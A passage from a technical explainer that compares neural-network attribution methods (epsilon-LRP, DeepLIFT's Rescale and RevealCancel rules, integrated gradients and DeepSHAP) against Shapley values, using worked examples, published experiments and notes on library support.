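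- In a ReLU network, epsilon-LRP equals gradient-times-input. For positive $z$, both $f(z)/z$ and $f'(z)$ are 1, and for negative $z$ both are 0.
- Epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule if the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and every activation function satisfies $f(0) = 0$. An all-zero input then produces a pre-activation of zero in the first layer, hence an output of zero, hence zeros in the next layer and so on to the end. With $z^0 = 0$ and $f(z^0) = 0$ at every unit, the Rescale slope becomes $f(z)/z$.

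Neither part contains the other, since they restrict different features of the network:

| Network | LRP = gradient-times-input? | LRP = Rescale with zero baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with biases | yes | not in general |
| ReLU without biases | yes | yes |
| Tanh without biases | not in general | yes |
| Sigmoid | not in general | not in general |

Sigmoids fail both tests because they output 0.5 at zero, which makes $f(z)/z$ grow without limit as $z$ approaches zero.

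The formula also lets software compute epsilon-LRP the way Captum computes DeepLIFT, with only the replacement slope changed. The formula applies to fully connected, convolutional and recurrent layers, but not to units that multiply two inputs together.

### Where the bias went

The Rescale rule gives different attributions for the single-unit example because the unit has a bias. At the zero baseline, the pre-activation is −3 and the output is 0. From the baseline to the actual input, the pre-activation rises by 5 and the output by 2, so the multiplier is 2/5 and the attributions are 4 × 2/5 = 1.6 and 1 × 2/5 = 0.4.

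The outputs on the four hybrid inputs are 0, 1, 0 and 2, the same as for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at $(2, 1)$, so the Shapley values are again 1.5 and 0.5.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-LRP, gradient-times-input | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The features raise the pre-activation by 5, but the first 3 units only bring it from −3 to the threshold at 0. LRP attributes those 3 units to the bias and gradient-times-input ignores them, so both methods give the features their full 4 and 1. The Rescale rule instead subtracts the 3 units from the features' attributions in proportion to how much each feature raised the pre-activation, 2.4 from $a$ and 0.6 from $b$.

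The Shapley value subtracts the threshold of 3 from the contributions of the features that are switched on while the unit is still below it. If $a$ is switched on first, all 3 is subtracted from its contribution. If $b$ is first, 1 is subtracted from $b$'s contribution, which leaves it at zero, and the other 2 is subtracted from $a$'s. The average subtraction is 2.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. Rescale is much closer to this than LRP is, and here it gives the stronger feature slightly too much. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, it gave the stronger feature too little, 1.33 instead of 1.5, so its error can go in either direction.

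The example also shows that LRP and DeepLIFT can differ even when every unit's baseline activation is zero. Lundberg and Lee link the two methods under this condition, and Shrikumar and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the methods then give similar results. This unit meets the condition, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(-3) = 0$, but LRP gives attributions of 4 and 1, while Rescale gives 1.6 and 0.4. The baseline pre-activation has to be zero as well, which Proposition 3 guarantees by ruling out biases. Alternatively, LRP can leave the bias out of its denominator. It then gives 1.6 and 0.4 here, the same as Rescale, but it no longer equals gradient-times-input.

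Trained networks usually have nonzero biases, and Shrikumar and colleagues gave this as the reason DeepLIFT did better in their 2016 experiments. One network had learned to detect DNA sequences that contained two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while gradient-times-input missed GATA.

### Networks without biases

A fourth method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to example. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that it also equals gradient-times-input when the baseline is zero and the ReLU network has no biases.

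The reason is that a bias-free ReLU network scales with its input. Multiplying every feature by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every pre-activation by $\alpha$ too, so no unit switches on or off, and

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x).$$

The points on the line from zero to $x$ are exactly these scaled copies of $x$. The same units are active at all of them except zero itself, so the gradient is constant along the line and its average equals its value at $x$. Differentiating the scaling equation with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives

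$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = f(x),$$

which is efficiency, because the output at the zero baseline is 0. So gradient-times-input, which generally lacks this property, has it in these networks. The proof also allows max-pooling, average pooling and leaky ReLUs.

Hesse and colleagues measured the effect by training three image classifiers, each with and without biases, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The gap is the mean relative difference between gradient-times-input and a numerical estimate of integrated gradients. Accuracy is the share of images whose correct label was among the network's top five guesses.

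| Network | Gap with biases | Gap without | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The small gaps that remain come from the numerical estimate, which took about 128 gradient evaluations to converge. The large gaps in the networks with biases matter more to anyone applying these methods to an existing model. The identity does not hold even roughly in those networks, so a proof for bias-free networks gives no reason to expect similar numbers. Retraining without biases lowered accuracy by up to 1.4 percentage points in these tests. It also forces the network to output zero for an all-zero input. Hesse and colleagues advise first checking whether a given model can do without biases.

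All four methods can agree with each other and still differ from the Shapley values. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which has no bias, with a zero baseline and the example $(3, 1)$, the output is 2. Epsilon-LRP, Rescale, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients all give attributions of 3 and −1. Shapley values instead average each input's effect over both orders of changing the inputs from the baseline to their example values. If $x_1$ changes first, it adds 3 and $x_2$ then subtracts 1. If $x_2$ changes first, it has no effect and $x_1$ then adds 2. The Shapley values are therefore 2.5 and −0.5. Agreement among the backward methods is evidence that a network meets the conditions above, but not that the attributions are close to Shapley values.

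### LRP rules that fall outside the identities

Many published "LRP" maps do not come from epsilon-LRP. Other rules, popular for image networks, treat positive and negative contributions differently:

- The z-plus rule divides relevance among the positive weighted activations only.
- The alpha-beta rule multiplies the positive shares by $\alpha$ and the negative shares by $\beta$, and subtracts the second from the first, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z-plus rule.
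- The gamma rule adds $\gamma$ times each positive weight to that weight before dividing the relevance, so a larger $\gamma$ favours positive attributions over negative ones, as *NoiseGrad* (2021) notes.

For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3, 1)$, these rules produce:

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-LRP | 3 | −1 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Z-plus | 2 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 4 | −2 |

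Each of the four rows adds up to 2, the output. The last three rules change how credit passes through the weights, whereas the formula of Ancona and colleagues changes only the slopes, so it does not cover them. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes this limitation for the alpha-beta rule and covers the rule with a different framework, in which two players move backward through the network.

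These rules can also produce relevance maps that barely depend on which class the network predicts. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed why this happens with the z-plus rule. Each layer of its backward pass multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Repeatedly multiplying by such matrices pulls different starting vectors toward a single direction. After enough layers, the map at the input has nearly the same pattern whatever relevance came from the top, and the last layers, which determine the predicted class, can change only its overall scale.

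To measure this, Sixt and colleagues injected pairs of random relevance vectors near the output and compared their directions after the backward pass. For most of the rules they tested, the vectors were almost parallel by the end of the pass on two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction). These rules included the alpha-beta rule at its most common setting, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. For one photograph, the z-plus maps explaining "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were nearly identical.

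DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP did not converge in this way. Epsilon-LRP avoids this because it is gradient-times-input, and the gradient's matrices contain negative entries. The DeepLIFT version in the tests tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other. When the researchers removed that influence, DeepLIFT converged too. A common compromise, using epsilon-LRP for the last few layers and alpha-beta for the convolutional ones, helped only partly. On VGG-16, the later layers could rescale regions of the map but not bring out different details within them.

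Later work disputes the interpretation more than the observation. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps represent the input information a network uses and should not be read as scores for the inputs. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes that relevance takes through the network as well as the final maps. It finds that randomizing a trained network's weights changed the routes even where the maps stayed similar. The problem is therefore partly that the final map loses differences between the routes, but that map is the output of an attribution method.

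### The same identity in transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain smooth activation functions, normalization layers and attention, so ordinary gradient-times-input no longer equals LRP. Recent implementations recover the identity by changing the gradient. Arras and colleagues replace an activation $g(z)$ with

$$z \cdot \left[\frac{g(z)}{z}\right]_{\text{constant}},$$

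where the software treats the bracket as a fixed number when it differentiates. The value is still $g(z)$, but the derivative is now $g(z)/z$, exactly the slope in Proposition 1. In normalization layers they hold the standard deviation constant, which makes those layers linear. Attention needs rules of its own for products. With these changes, one ordinary backward pass followed by multiplication with the input gives the LRP attributions. For AttnLRP, a variant with different attention rules, this ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that computes relevance explicitly at each layer.

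Gradient-times-input can perform much worse without the modification. The same researchers tested whether each method could find the subject of a sentence when a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. On Llama-3.2-1B, the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens (words or word pieces) in 88% of cases with AttnLRP, 69% with LRP, 37% with unmodified gradient-times-input and 24% with random scores. On GPT2-small, unmodified gradient-times-input did slightly worse than random.

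## The RevealCancel rule: separate credit for positive and negative inputs

The Rescale rule applies one multiplier to all of a unit's inputs, even when one input cancels another. Shrikumar and colleagues showed how this can mislead, using a small network that outputs the smaller of two numbers. They proposed a second rule for activation functions, RevealCancel, which gives one multiplier to the inputs that raise a unit's pre-activation and another to the inputs that lower it. RevealCancel often comes closer to the Shapley values than Rescale does, but few current libraries include it.

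### The minimum of two numbers

A single ReLU is enough to compute a minimum:

$$\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

If $a$ is larger, the ReLU outputs $a - b$, and subtracting that from $a$ leaves $b$. If $b$ is larger, the ReLU outputs 0, so the result is $a$.

With $a = 5$, $b = 3$ and a zero baseline, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 1. The contributions of $a$ and $b$ to the ReLU's output are then 5 and −3. The network subtracts this output from $a$, so their contributions to the final output through the ReLU are −5 and 3. The direct path from $a$ to the final output adds 5 to its contribution, so the attributions are 0 for $a$ and 3 for $b$.

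The zero is misleading because returning $a$ to its baseline would lower the output from 3 to 0. The Shapley values are equal, at 1.5 each, as in the earlier example of a minimum.

Rescale's attributions are also unstable. If $a$ falls from 5 to 2.9, the output barely changes, but all the credit moves to $a$ and the attributions become 2.9 and 0. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients also give all the credit to the smaller input.

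Shrikumar and colleagues trace the failure to a dependency between the inputs. The input $b$ contributes −3 to the ReLU only because there is a positive $a$ for it to cancel. If $a$ were 0, $b$ would lower the pre-activation to −3 and the ReLU would stay at 0.

### Two players at each unit

RevealCancel first sorts the contributions to a unit's pre-activation by sign. Let $\Delta z^+$ be the sum of all the positive terms $w_i \Delta x_i$ and $\Delta z^-$ the sum of all the negative ones. The rule treats these two sums as players in a game and gives each its Shapley value. For an activation function $g$ with baseline pre-activation $z^0$, the positive part gets

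$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0 + \Delta z^+) - g(z^0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0 + \Delta z^+ + \Delta z^-) - g(z^0 + \Delta z^-)\bigr]$$

and the negative part gets

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0 + \Delta z^-) - g(z^0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0 + \Delta z^+ + \Delta z^-) - g(z^0 + \Delta z^+)\bigr].$$

In each formula, the first bracket is the effect of adding that part first, and the second is the effect of adding it after the other part. For the ReLU in the example, $z^0 = 0$, $\Delta z^+ = 5$ and $\Delta z^- = -3$:

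| Order | Effect of the positive part | Effect of the negative part |
|---|---|---|
| Positive part first | ReLU(5) − ReLU(0) = 5 | ReLU(2) − ReLU(5) = −3 |
| Negative part first | ReLU(2) − ReLU(−3) = 2 | ReLU(−3) − ReLU(0) = 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | −1.5 |

The averages add up to 2, the rise in the ReLU's output. They always add up to the unit's $\Delta y$ because the middle terms cancel in the sum, so the rule preserves efficiency.

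Each part then has its own multiplier, 3.5/5 = 0.7 for the positive part and −1.5/−3 = 0.5 for the negative part. In the full network, $a$ gets 5 directly and loses 3.5 through the ReLU, which leaves 1.5. $b$ contributes −1.5 to the ReLU, which becomes 1.5 after the subtraction. Both attributions now equal the Shapley values. The same calculation gives each feature half of $\min(a, b)$ for any non-negative $a$ and $b$, so the attributions no longer switch suddenly at $a = b$.

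The method still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, and it never runs the whole network on a hybrid input. At each unit, it keeps two sums instead of one and evaluates the activation function at two more points, $z^0 + \Delta z^+$ and $z^0 + \Delta z^-$.

### When the two parts cancel completely

With the values swapped to $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, the ReLU outputs 0 for both the reference and the actual input. Rescale passes nothing back through the ReLU and gives $a$ all the credit. RevealCancel gives the positive part 1.5 and the negative part −1.5, because $a$ alone would have raised the ReLU's output to 3.

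The next step of the calculation must preserve these two amounts. In an affine layer, a unit's whole difference normally goes to the positive or negative side of the unit it feeds, depending on the sign of the weight times the difference, but a difference of zero has no sign. Setting the multiplier to zero would satisfy efficiency but lose the 1.5 and the −1.5. Shrikumar and colleagues instead use half the weight for each side. In the example, $a$ gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and $b$ gets 1.5, as it should.

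### One group of inputs or two

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) describes both DeepLIFT rules as Shapley calculations with grouped players. Under Rescale, all the inputs to a unit form one group. The group is the only player, so its Shapley value is the unit's whole output difference, and each input gets a share in proportion to its contribution to the pre-activation. RevealCancel uses two groups, calculates their Shapley values exactly, then divides each value proportionally among the group's members.

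Chen and colleagues (2021) generalise this to a *k*-partition approximation, which splits the inputs into $K$ groups. The result is exact for a unit when each group contains one input. But $K$ groups can be on or off in $2^K$ combinations, so the amount of computation grows exponentially, and an exact result for a unit with 100 inputs would need about $10^{30}$ evaluations of its activation function.

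Because of this grouping, RevealCancel can improve on Rescale only where a unit receives both positive and negative contributions. In the earlier example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3, 1)$, each group has one member, so RevealCancel gives the exact Shapley values of 2.5 and −0.5, where Rescale gave 3 and −1. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at $(2, 1)$, both contributions are in the positive group, so RevealCancel gives the same 1.33 and 0.67 as Rescale, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5.

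### Three inputs

With three inputs, at least two share a group. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c)$ at $(4, 1, -3)$ with a zero baseline, the positive contributions total 5 and the negative one is −3. These totals match the minimum example, so the groups again get 3.5 and −1.5. The two positive inputs split the 3.5 in the ratio 4 to 1.

| Method | $a = 4$ | $b = 1$ | $c = -3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, gradient-times-input | 4 | 1 | −3 |
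| RevealCancel | 2.8 | 0.7 | −1.5 |
| Exact Shapley value | 2.83 | 0.83 | −1.67 |

Adding up the absolute errors gives 2.67 for Rescale and 0.33 for RevealCancel. The remaining error has two causes.

First, RevealCancel uses only orders in which $c$ comes before both positive inputs or after both. In a third of all possible orders, $c$ comes between them. Adding $c$ then lowers the output by 3 if $a$ is already on, but only by 1 if $b$ is, because the ReLU output cannot fall below zero. Including these orders changes the average effect of $c$ from −1.5 to −1.67.

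Second, the proportional split is wrong within the positive group. The exact values of $a$ and $b$ add up to 3.67, and splitting that total 4 to 1 would give $b$ 0.73 instead of 0.83.

### A case where Rescale is better

Shrikumar and colleagues present RevealCancel as an improved approximation to the Shapley values, but the improvement is not guaranteed. Consider a unit with a bias, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c - 1)$, at $(2, 2, -1)$ with a zero baseline:

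| Method | $a = 2$ | $b = 2$ | $c = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 1.33 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| RevealCancel | 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.5 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1.33 | 1.33 | −0.67 |

Rescale gives the exact Shapley values here, but RevealCancel does not. Switching on $c$ lowers the output by 1 if at least one positive input is already on, and has no effect otherwise. At least one positive input precedes $c$ in two thirds of the orders, so the Shapley value of $c$ is −2/3. The Rescale multiplier happens to be 2/3 as well, since the pre-activation rises by 3 and the output by 2. RevealCancel switches both positive inputs on together, so $c$ comes after them only half the time and receives −1/2.

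Rescale succeeds here only because of the particular numbers, but RevealCancel's weakness is more general. When many small positive inputs easily carry a unit past its threshold, a negative input would reduce the output in most orders of adding the inputs. RevealCancel still gives the orders in which it does so a weight of one half.

### Moving the dividing line

The groups can also be divided at a value other than zero. In their 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues tested a variant called RevealCancel-Mean, whose name suggests a split at the mean contribution. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at $(2, 1)$, the contributions are 2 and 1, so a split at their mean of 1.5 would put each input in its own group and give it its exact Shapley value. The same would hold for any unit with two unequal contributions, whatever their signs.

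The test used a single unit with four inputs,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + 100),$$

and a zero baseline. The researchers drew 100 examples with values between −1,000 and 1,000, computed the exact Shapley values and measured each rule's mean absolute error. RevealCancel-Mean was much more accurate than Rescale and modestly more accurate than the original RevealCancel, with no increase in the order of the computing cost.

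This is direct evidence about approximation error, which the better-known DeepLIFT experiments do not provide, but it comes from one artificial unit. The unit's bias is small compared with most of its inputs, and there are no further layers in which errors could grow or cancel. Chen and colleagues used Rescale for most of their other experiments and called for more empirical work on RevealCancel.

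### Erasing pixels from handwritten digits

Shrikumar and colleagues evaluated RevealCancel on two tasks in their 2017 DeepLIFT paper. For the first, they trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before the output, and classified 99.2% of the test images correctly.

The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. Each attribution method scored every pixel once for the original digit and once for the target digit. The researchers subtracted the second score from the first and ranked the pixels by the difference. They then erased up to 157 of the highest-ranked pixels (20% of the image), skipping any whose difference was not positive. With a good ranking, the erased pixels should be the strokes that belong to the 8 but not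 to the 3. The researchers measured success by how far the network's log-odds moved from the original digit toward the target, over 1,000 test images of the original digit.

DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did better than all the other backward methods in the comparison, including gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at every ReLU, was poor at telling the classes apart, perhaps because those signals include evidence against a digit. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale on various layers made DeepLIFT's results worse.

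Integrated gradients gave similar results with 5 and 10 steps along its path, so it probably did not perform worse because it used too few steps.

The result supports RevealCancel as a way to find pixels that distinguish two digits, but it is only indirect evidence that the rule approximates Shapley values accurately. Erasing a pixel sets it to zero, its baseline value, so each edited image is a hybrid input. The test evaluates the network on one hybrid per image and method, whereas a Shapley value averages over all hybrids. A method could also rank the pixels well and still get the sizes of the attributions wrong.

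### Finding two motifs in DNA

The second task used the simulated DNA on which gradient-times-input scores had jumped at a threshold. The researchers generated sequences of 200 letters, drawing A and T with probability 0.3 each and C and G with probability 0.2 each. They inserted the binding patterns, called motifs, of two regulatory proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, so they knew which parts of each sequence mattered. A quarter of the sequences contained both kinds of motif, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. A sequence could contain up to three copies of a motif at random positions.

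A network with two convolutional layers, an averaging layer and one fully connected layer learned to predict whether a sequence contained the GATA1 motif, whether it contained the TAL1 motif and whether it contained both. All the attribution methods used the same baseline.

For every test sequence, the researchers found the five stretches that best matched each motif and added up the attributions within each stretch. They looked for several patterns:

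- TAL1 motifs should score high on the TAL1 question and low on the GATA1 question, and the reverse should hold for GATA1 motifs.
- Stronger matches should score higher than weaker ones.
- On the question about both motifs, each motif should score high, and higher still when the other is present.

Detecting whether both motifs are present resembles the minimum function, because a strong signal from one motif is not enough without the other. Rescale had a similar problem here, giving a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less in some sequences that contained both motifs. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients did the same. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected the problem.

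Guided backpropagation, here multiplied by the input's difference from the baseline, never missed a strong TAL1 match in this way either. But it gave TAL1 motifs positive scores on the GATA1 question, where they were irrelevant. On the question about both motifs, it did not score TAL1 motifs higher when GATA1 was present.

The RevealCancel scores fell into tiers, which Shrikumar and colleagues traced to repeated motifs. If a sequence contains several copies of TAL1, the copies share the credit for the motif's presence. That is reasonable when the question is whether the motif is present at all, but a low score for one copy doesn't necessarily mean a weak match.

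DeepLIFT worked best on this task with RevealCancel on the fully connected layer and Rescale on the two convolutional layers. This combination still detected both motifs and produced less noise elsewhere in the sequence than using RevealCancel on every layer.

### Why RevealCancel can pass on noise

Shrikumar and colleagues explain this result by pointing to units that stay inactive. In a network trained on DNA, a convolutional unit may act as a motif detector that fires only if enough letters match. If it does not fire, the partial matches and mismatches in its input may be noise, and someone looking for motifs would want them to get no credit.

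The two rules differ on $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 2)$ at $(3, -3)$ with a zero baseline, where $p$ stands for matching letters and $q$ for mismatches. The pre-activation is −2 and the output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so Rescale gives $p$ and $q$ zero credit. RevealCancel gives $p$ 0.5 and $q$ −0.5 because $p$ alone would have raised the output to 1.

These are the exact Shapley values, so by that standard Rescale is wrong. The behaviour that looks like noise here also produced the right answer for $\min(3, 5)$, where the ReLU was inactive in both passes. In that network the cancelled input mattered because $a$ affected the output by another route. A local rule uses the same calculation in both cases, so it does not distinguish interesting cancelled signals from uninteresting ones.

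Convolutional layers make the problem worse because they apply every detector at every position, and most of the resulting units are inactive. Each inactive unit can still pass small positive and negative amounts to the letters beneath it. These amounts cancel in the total, so efficiency holds, but they can clutter the map of individual letters. The dependence between GATA1 and TAL1 matters in the fully connected layer, which combines evidence about motifs from the whole sequence.

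This explanation fits the results, but the researchers only believed it and did not test it separately. It also does not apply to the digits, where adding Rescale to the mixture made the results worse. The choice of rule therefore depends on the network and the purpose. Someone searching for motifs may reasonably prefer the mixture, even though it replaces some correct Shapley values with zeros.

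### Software

The original DeepLIFT software from the Kundaje Lab lets users apply Rescale or RevealCancel to every layer, or choose a genomics setting that uses RevealCancel on fully connected layers and Rescale on convolutional ones. The lab tested the current version with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14, both from 2019 or earlier. The code has not changed since about 2022, according to the repository index Ecosyste.ms.

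Most newer libraries leave out RevealCancel. Koenen and Wright compared six packages and found the rule in only two, the original software and their own R package, innsight. Captum, SHAP, iNNvestigate and Zennit did not include it. PyHealth, a library for machine learning on medical data, also uses the Rescale multiplier in its version of DeepLIFT.

Even innsight applies RevealCancel only when an activation function is part of an affine layer or comes immediately after one. If another operation, such as batch normalization, comes between them, the package uses Rescale for that part of the network, even if the user selected RevealCancel.

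The main obstacle to implementing RevealCancel is that most libraries, like Captum, implement DeepLIFT by replacing derivatives during backpropagation. This suits Rescale, which needs only the unit's own pre-activation and output for the input and the reference. RevealCancel also needs separate sums of the positive and negative contributions from the previous layer, and it sends a different multiplier to each group. Koenen and Wright point out that replacing derivatives works easily only for rules that do not depend on neighbouring layers.

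As of June 2026, Captum's documentation still listed Rescale as the only supported rule, with RevealCancel planned for a later release. The "DeepLIFT" attributions that researchers report from Captum or SHAP are therefore normally Rescale attributions, and the 2017 results for RevealCancel are not evidence of their quality.

Captum's newer code handles the minimum function correctly when a model calls PyTorch's built-in function for the minimum of two tensors. It averages over the two orders of switching the inputs on, which gives 1.5 and 1.5 for $\min(5, 3)$. If the model instead computes the minimum as $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, Captum applies Rescale to the ReLU and gives 0 and 3. The two models have the same outputs and Shapley values for every input, but their attributions depend on how the programmer wrote the function.

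## DeepSHAP: chaining the Shapley values of single components

Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP, which later papers write as DeepSHAP, uses Shapley values at every component of a network, whereas RevealCancel uses them only at activation functions. It gives the same attributions as the Rescale rule when there is one baseline and the network consists only of affine maps and activation functions. Deep SHAP was meant to improve on DeepLIFT for components that take the maximum of several inputs. Since a correction in 2019, it also averages over many baselines.

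### The four equations

A component is a piece of the network simple enough that its exact Shapley values are cheap to compute. Lundberg and Lee illustrate the method with two stages. Inputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ feed components $f_1$ and $f_2$, whose outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ feed a final component $f_3$. With a prime marking baseline values, the steps are:

1. Compute the Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for $f_3$ alone, and divide each by the input's difference from its baseline:
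$$m_{x_j \to f_3} = \frac{\phi_j(f_3, x)}{x_j - x'_j}$$
2. Do the same for $f_1$ and $f_2$:
$$m_{y_i \to f_j} = \frac{\phi_i(f_j, y)}{y_i - y'_i}$$
3. Multiply along each path and add up the paths:
$$m_{y_i \to f_3} = \sum_{j} m_{y_i \to f_j}\, m_{x_j \to f_3}$$
4. Multiply by the input's difference:
$$\phi_i(f_3, y) \approx m_{y_i \to f_3}\,(y_i - y'_i)$$

The first three equations define multipliers. The fourth is an approximation because the multipliers describe only the whole step from baseline to example, while the Shapley value also depends on the hybrid inputs.

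For example, let $f_1 = y_1 + y_2$, $f_2 = 2y_2$ and $f_3 = \max(x_1, x_2)$, with a zero baseline and the input $(y_1, y_2) = (3, 2)$. Then $x_1 = 5$, $x_2 = 4$ and the output is 5. If $x_1$ is switched on first, it adds 5 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ is switched on first, it adds 4 and $x_1$ adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 3 and 2 for the maximum, so the multipliers are 3/5 = 0.6 and 2/4 = 0.5.

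The input $y_1$ reaches the output only through $x_1$, so its multiplier is 0.6 and its attribution is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The input $y_2$ reaches the output by two paths, so its multiplier is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.6 and its attribution is 2 × 1.6 = 3.2. The two attributions add up to 5, as they must. Running the whole function on the four hybrid inputs gives outputs of 0, 3, 4 and 5, so the exact Shapley values are 2 and 3. The chained result is therefore off by 0.2 for each input, even though each component's Shapley values were exact.

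### Components with cheap exact values

Lundberg and Lee list three components whose Shapley values are easy to compute: linear functions, activation functions with one input, and max pooling.

The resulting multiplier is the weight for an affine map and $\Delta y / \Delta z$ for an activation function, because the function's only input receives all of the attribution. These are DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules. Lundberg and Lee had objected that DeepLIFT's rules were intuitive but chosen heuristically, yet their own derivation gives the same rules in a plain network.

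However, the result depends on what counts as one component. In 2019, Chen and colleagues pointed out that the Rescale rule treats the affine map and the activation function as separate functions. Treating them as one component would avoid any error within a unit, but exact values for a unit with many inputs usually take too much computation. RevealCancel, which divides the inputs into two groups, falls between these two approaches. Using exact Shapley values for components is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because smaller components make the values easier to compute but make the result depend more on the chaining step.

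### The maximum of three scores

DeepSHAP offers something new for the maximum function. Lundberg and Lee illustrate this function with three men who earn money according to the highest score any of them achieves. The first answers 5 questions correctly, the second 4 and the third none, so the profit is $5.

DeepLIFT's rule for a maximum gives all the credit to the winning input, here (5, 0, 0). For the Shapley value, the third man never matters, and the first two are in the same position as $x_1$ and $x_2$ above:

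| Order of the first two | First man adds | Second man adds | Third man adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man before second | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second man before first | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A quicker method gives the same numbers when all the inputs have the same baseline. Either of the first two men could have earned the first $4, so they share it equally. Only the first man could have earned the fifth dollar, so he keeps it. For general use, Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm called Max SHAP, which sorts the inputs and works out how likely each one is to raise the maximum. With $M$ inputs, it takes time proportional to $M^2$ instead of $M2^M$. For a 3 × 3 pooling window, $M^2$ is 81 and $M2^M$ is 4,608.

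Both splits satisfy efficiency, but the winner-takes-all rule is unstable near a tie. If the second man's score rises from 4.9 to 5.1, his share jumps from nothing to the full $5.10, while his Shapley value rises only from $2.45 to $2.60. The error also propagates back through the network. In the two-stage example above, giving all the credit to $x_1$ produces attributions of 3 for $y_1$ and 2 for $y_2$, which ranks the inputs in the wrong order. DeepSHAP's attributions of 1.8 and 3.2 at least rank them correctly.

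### The user study and the digit test

Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people, recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to divide the $5 among the three men. They compared the most common answer with the Shapley values, DeepLIFT and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour around the example. The Shapley values matched people's answers much more closely than the other methods did. A companion study with 30 people, using the sickness score described earlier, found the same.

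This is modest evidence, from two short stories and fewer than a hundred answers, about which division of credit people find natural for a function they understand. It doesn't test the chaining. In the max story the whole model is one component, so DeepSHAP is exact by construction.

Their second experiment repeated the DeepLIFT paper's test of erasing pixels to turn an 8 into a 3, using the same trained network and 20 random images. They compared the original DeepLIFT, the 2017 revision designed to match Shapley values more closely, LIME, and a method they labelled SHAP. They concluded that methods that estimated Shapley values better did better on the task.

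The results labeled SHAP came from Kernel SHAP, which runs the model on many hybrid inputs (here, 50,000 samples per image) and recovers Shapley values from a weighted linear regression. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about DeepSHAP, even though it appears in the paper that introduced DeepSHAP. The comparison is also uneven, because the two DeepLIFT versions explained a normalized form of the last linear layer, while Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the model's output. I read the experiment as mild support for the Shapley value as a target.

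### From the mean baseline to many baselines

The 2017 version of DeepSHAP used a single baseline, the mean of the training inputs. Lundberg and Lee derived this baseline from their definition of the value of a set of known features, which is the model's expected output given those features. To make that computable, they first assumed that the features are independent, so that the absent ones can take their values from other examples in the data. They then assumed that the model is linear, so they could replace the average output over those examples with the output at the average example.

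Chen and colleagues identified the second step as a mistake for nonlinear models and removed it. Their 2019 paper proves that the Shapley values for a whole set of baselines $D$, often called a background distribution, are the average of the single-baseline values:

$$\phi_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x' \in D} \phi_i(x').$$

With many baselines, the value of a feature set $S$ is the average of $v(S)$ over the baselines. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences between such values, so it equals the average of the Shapley values computed with each baseline separately.

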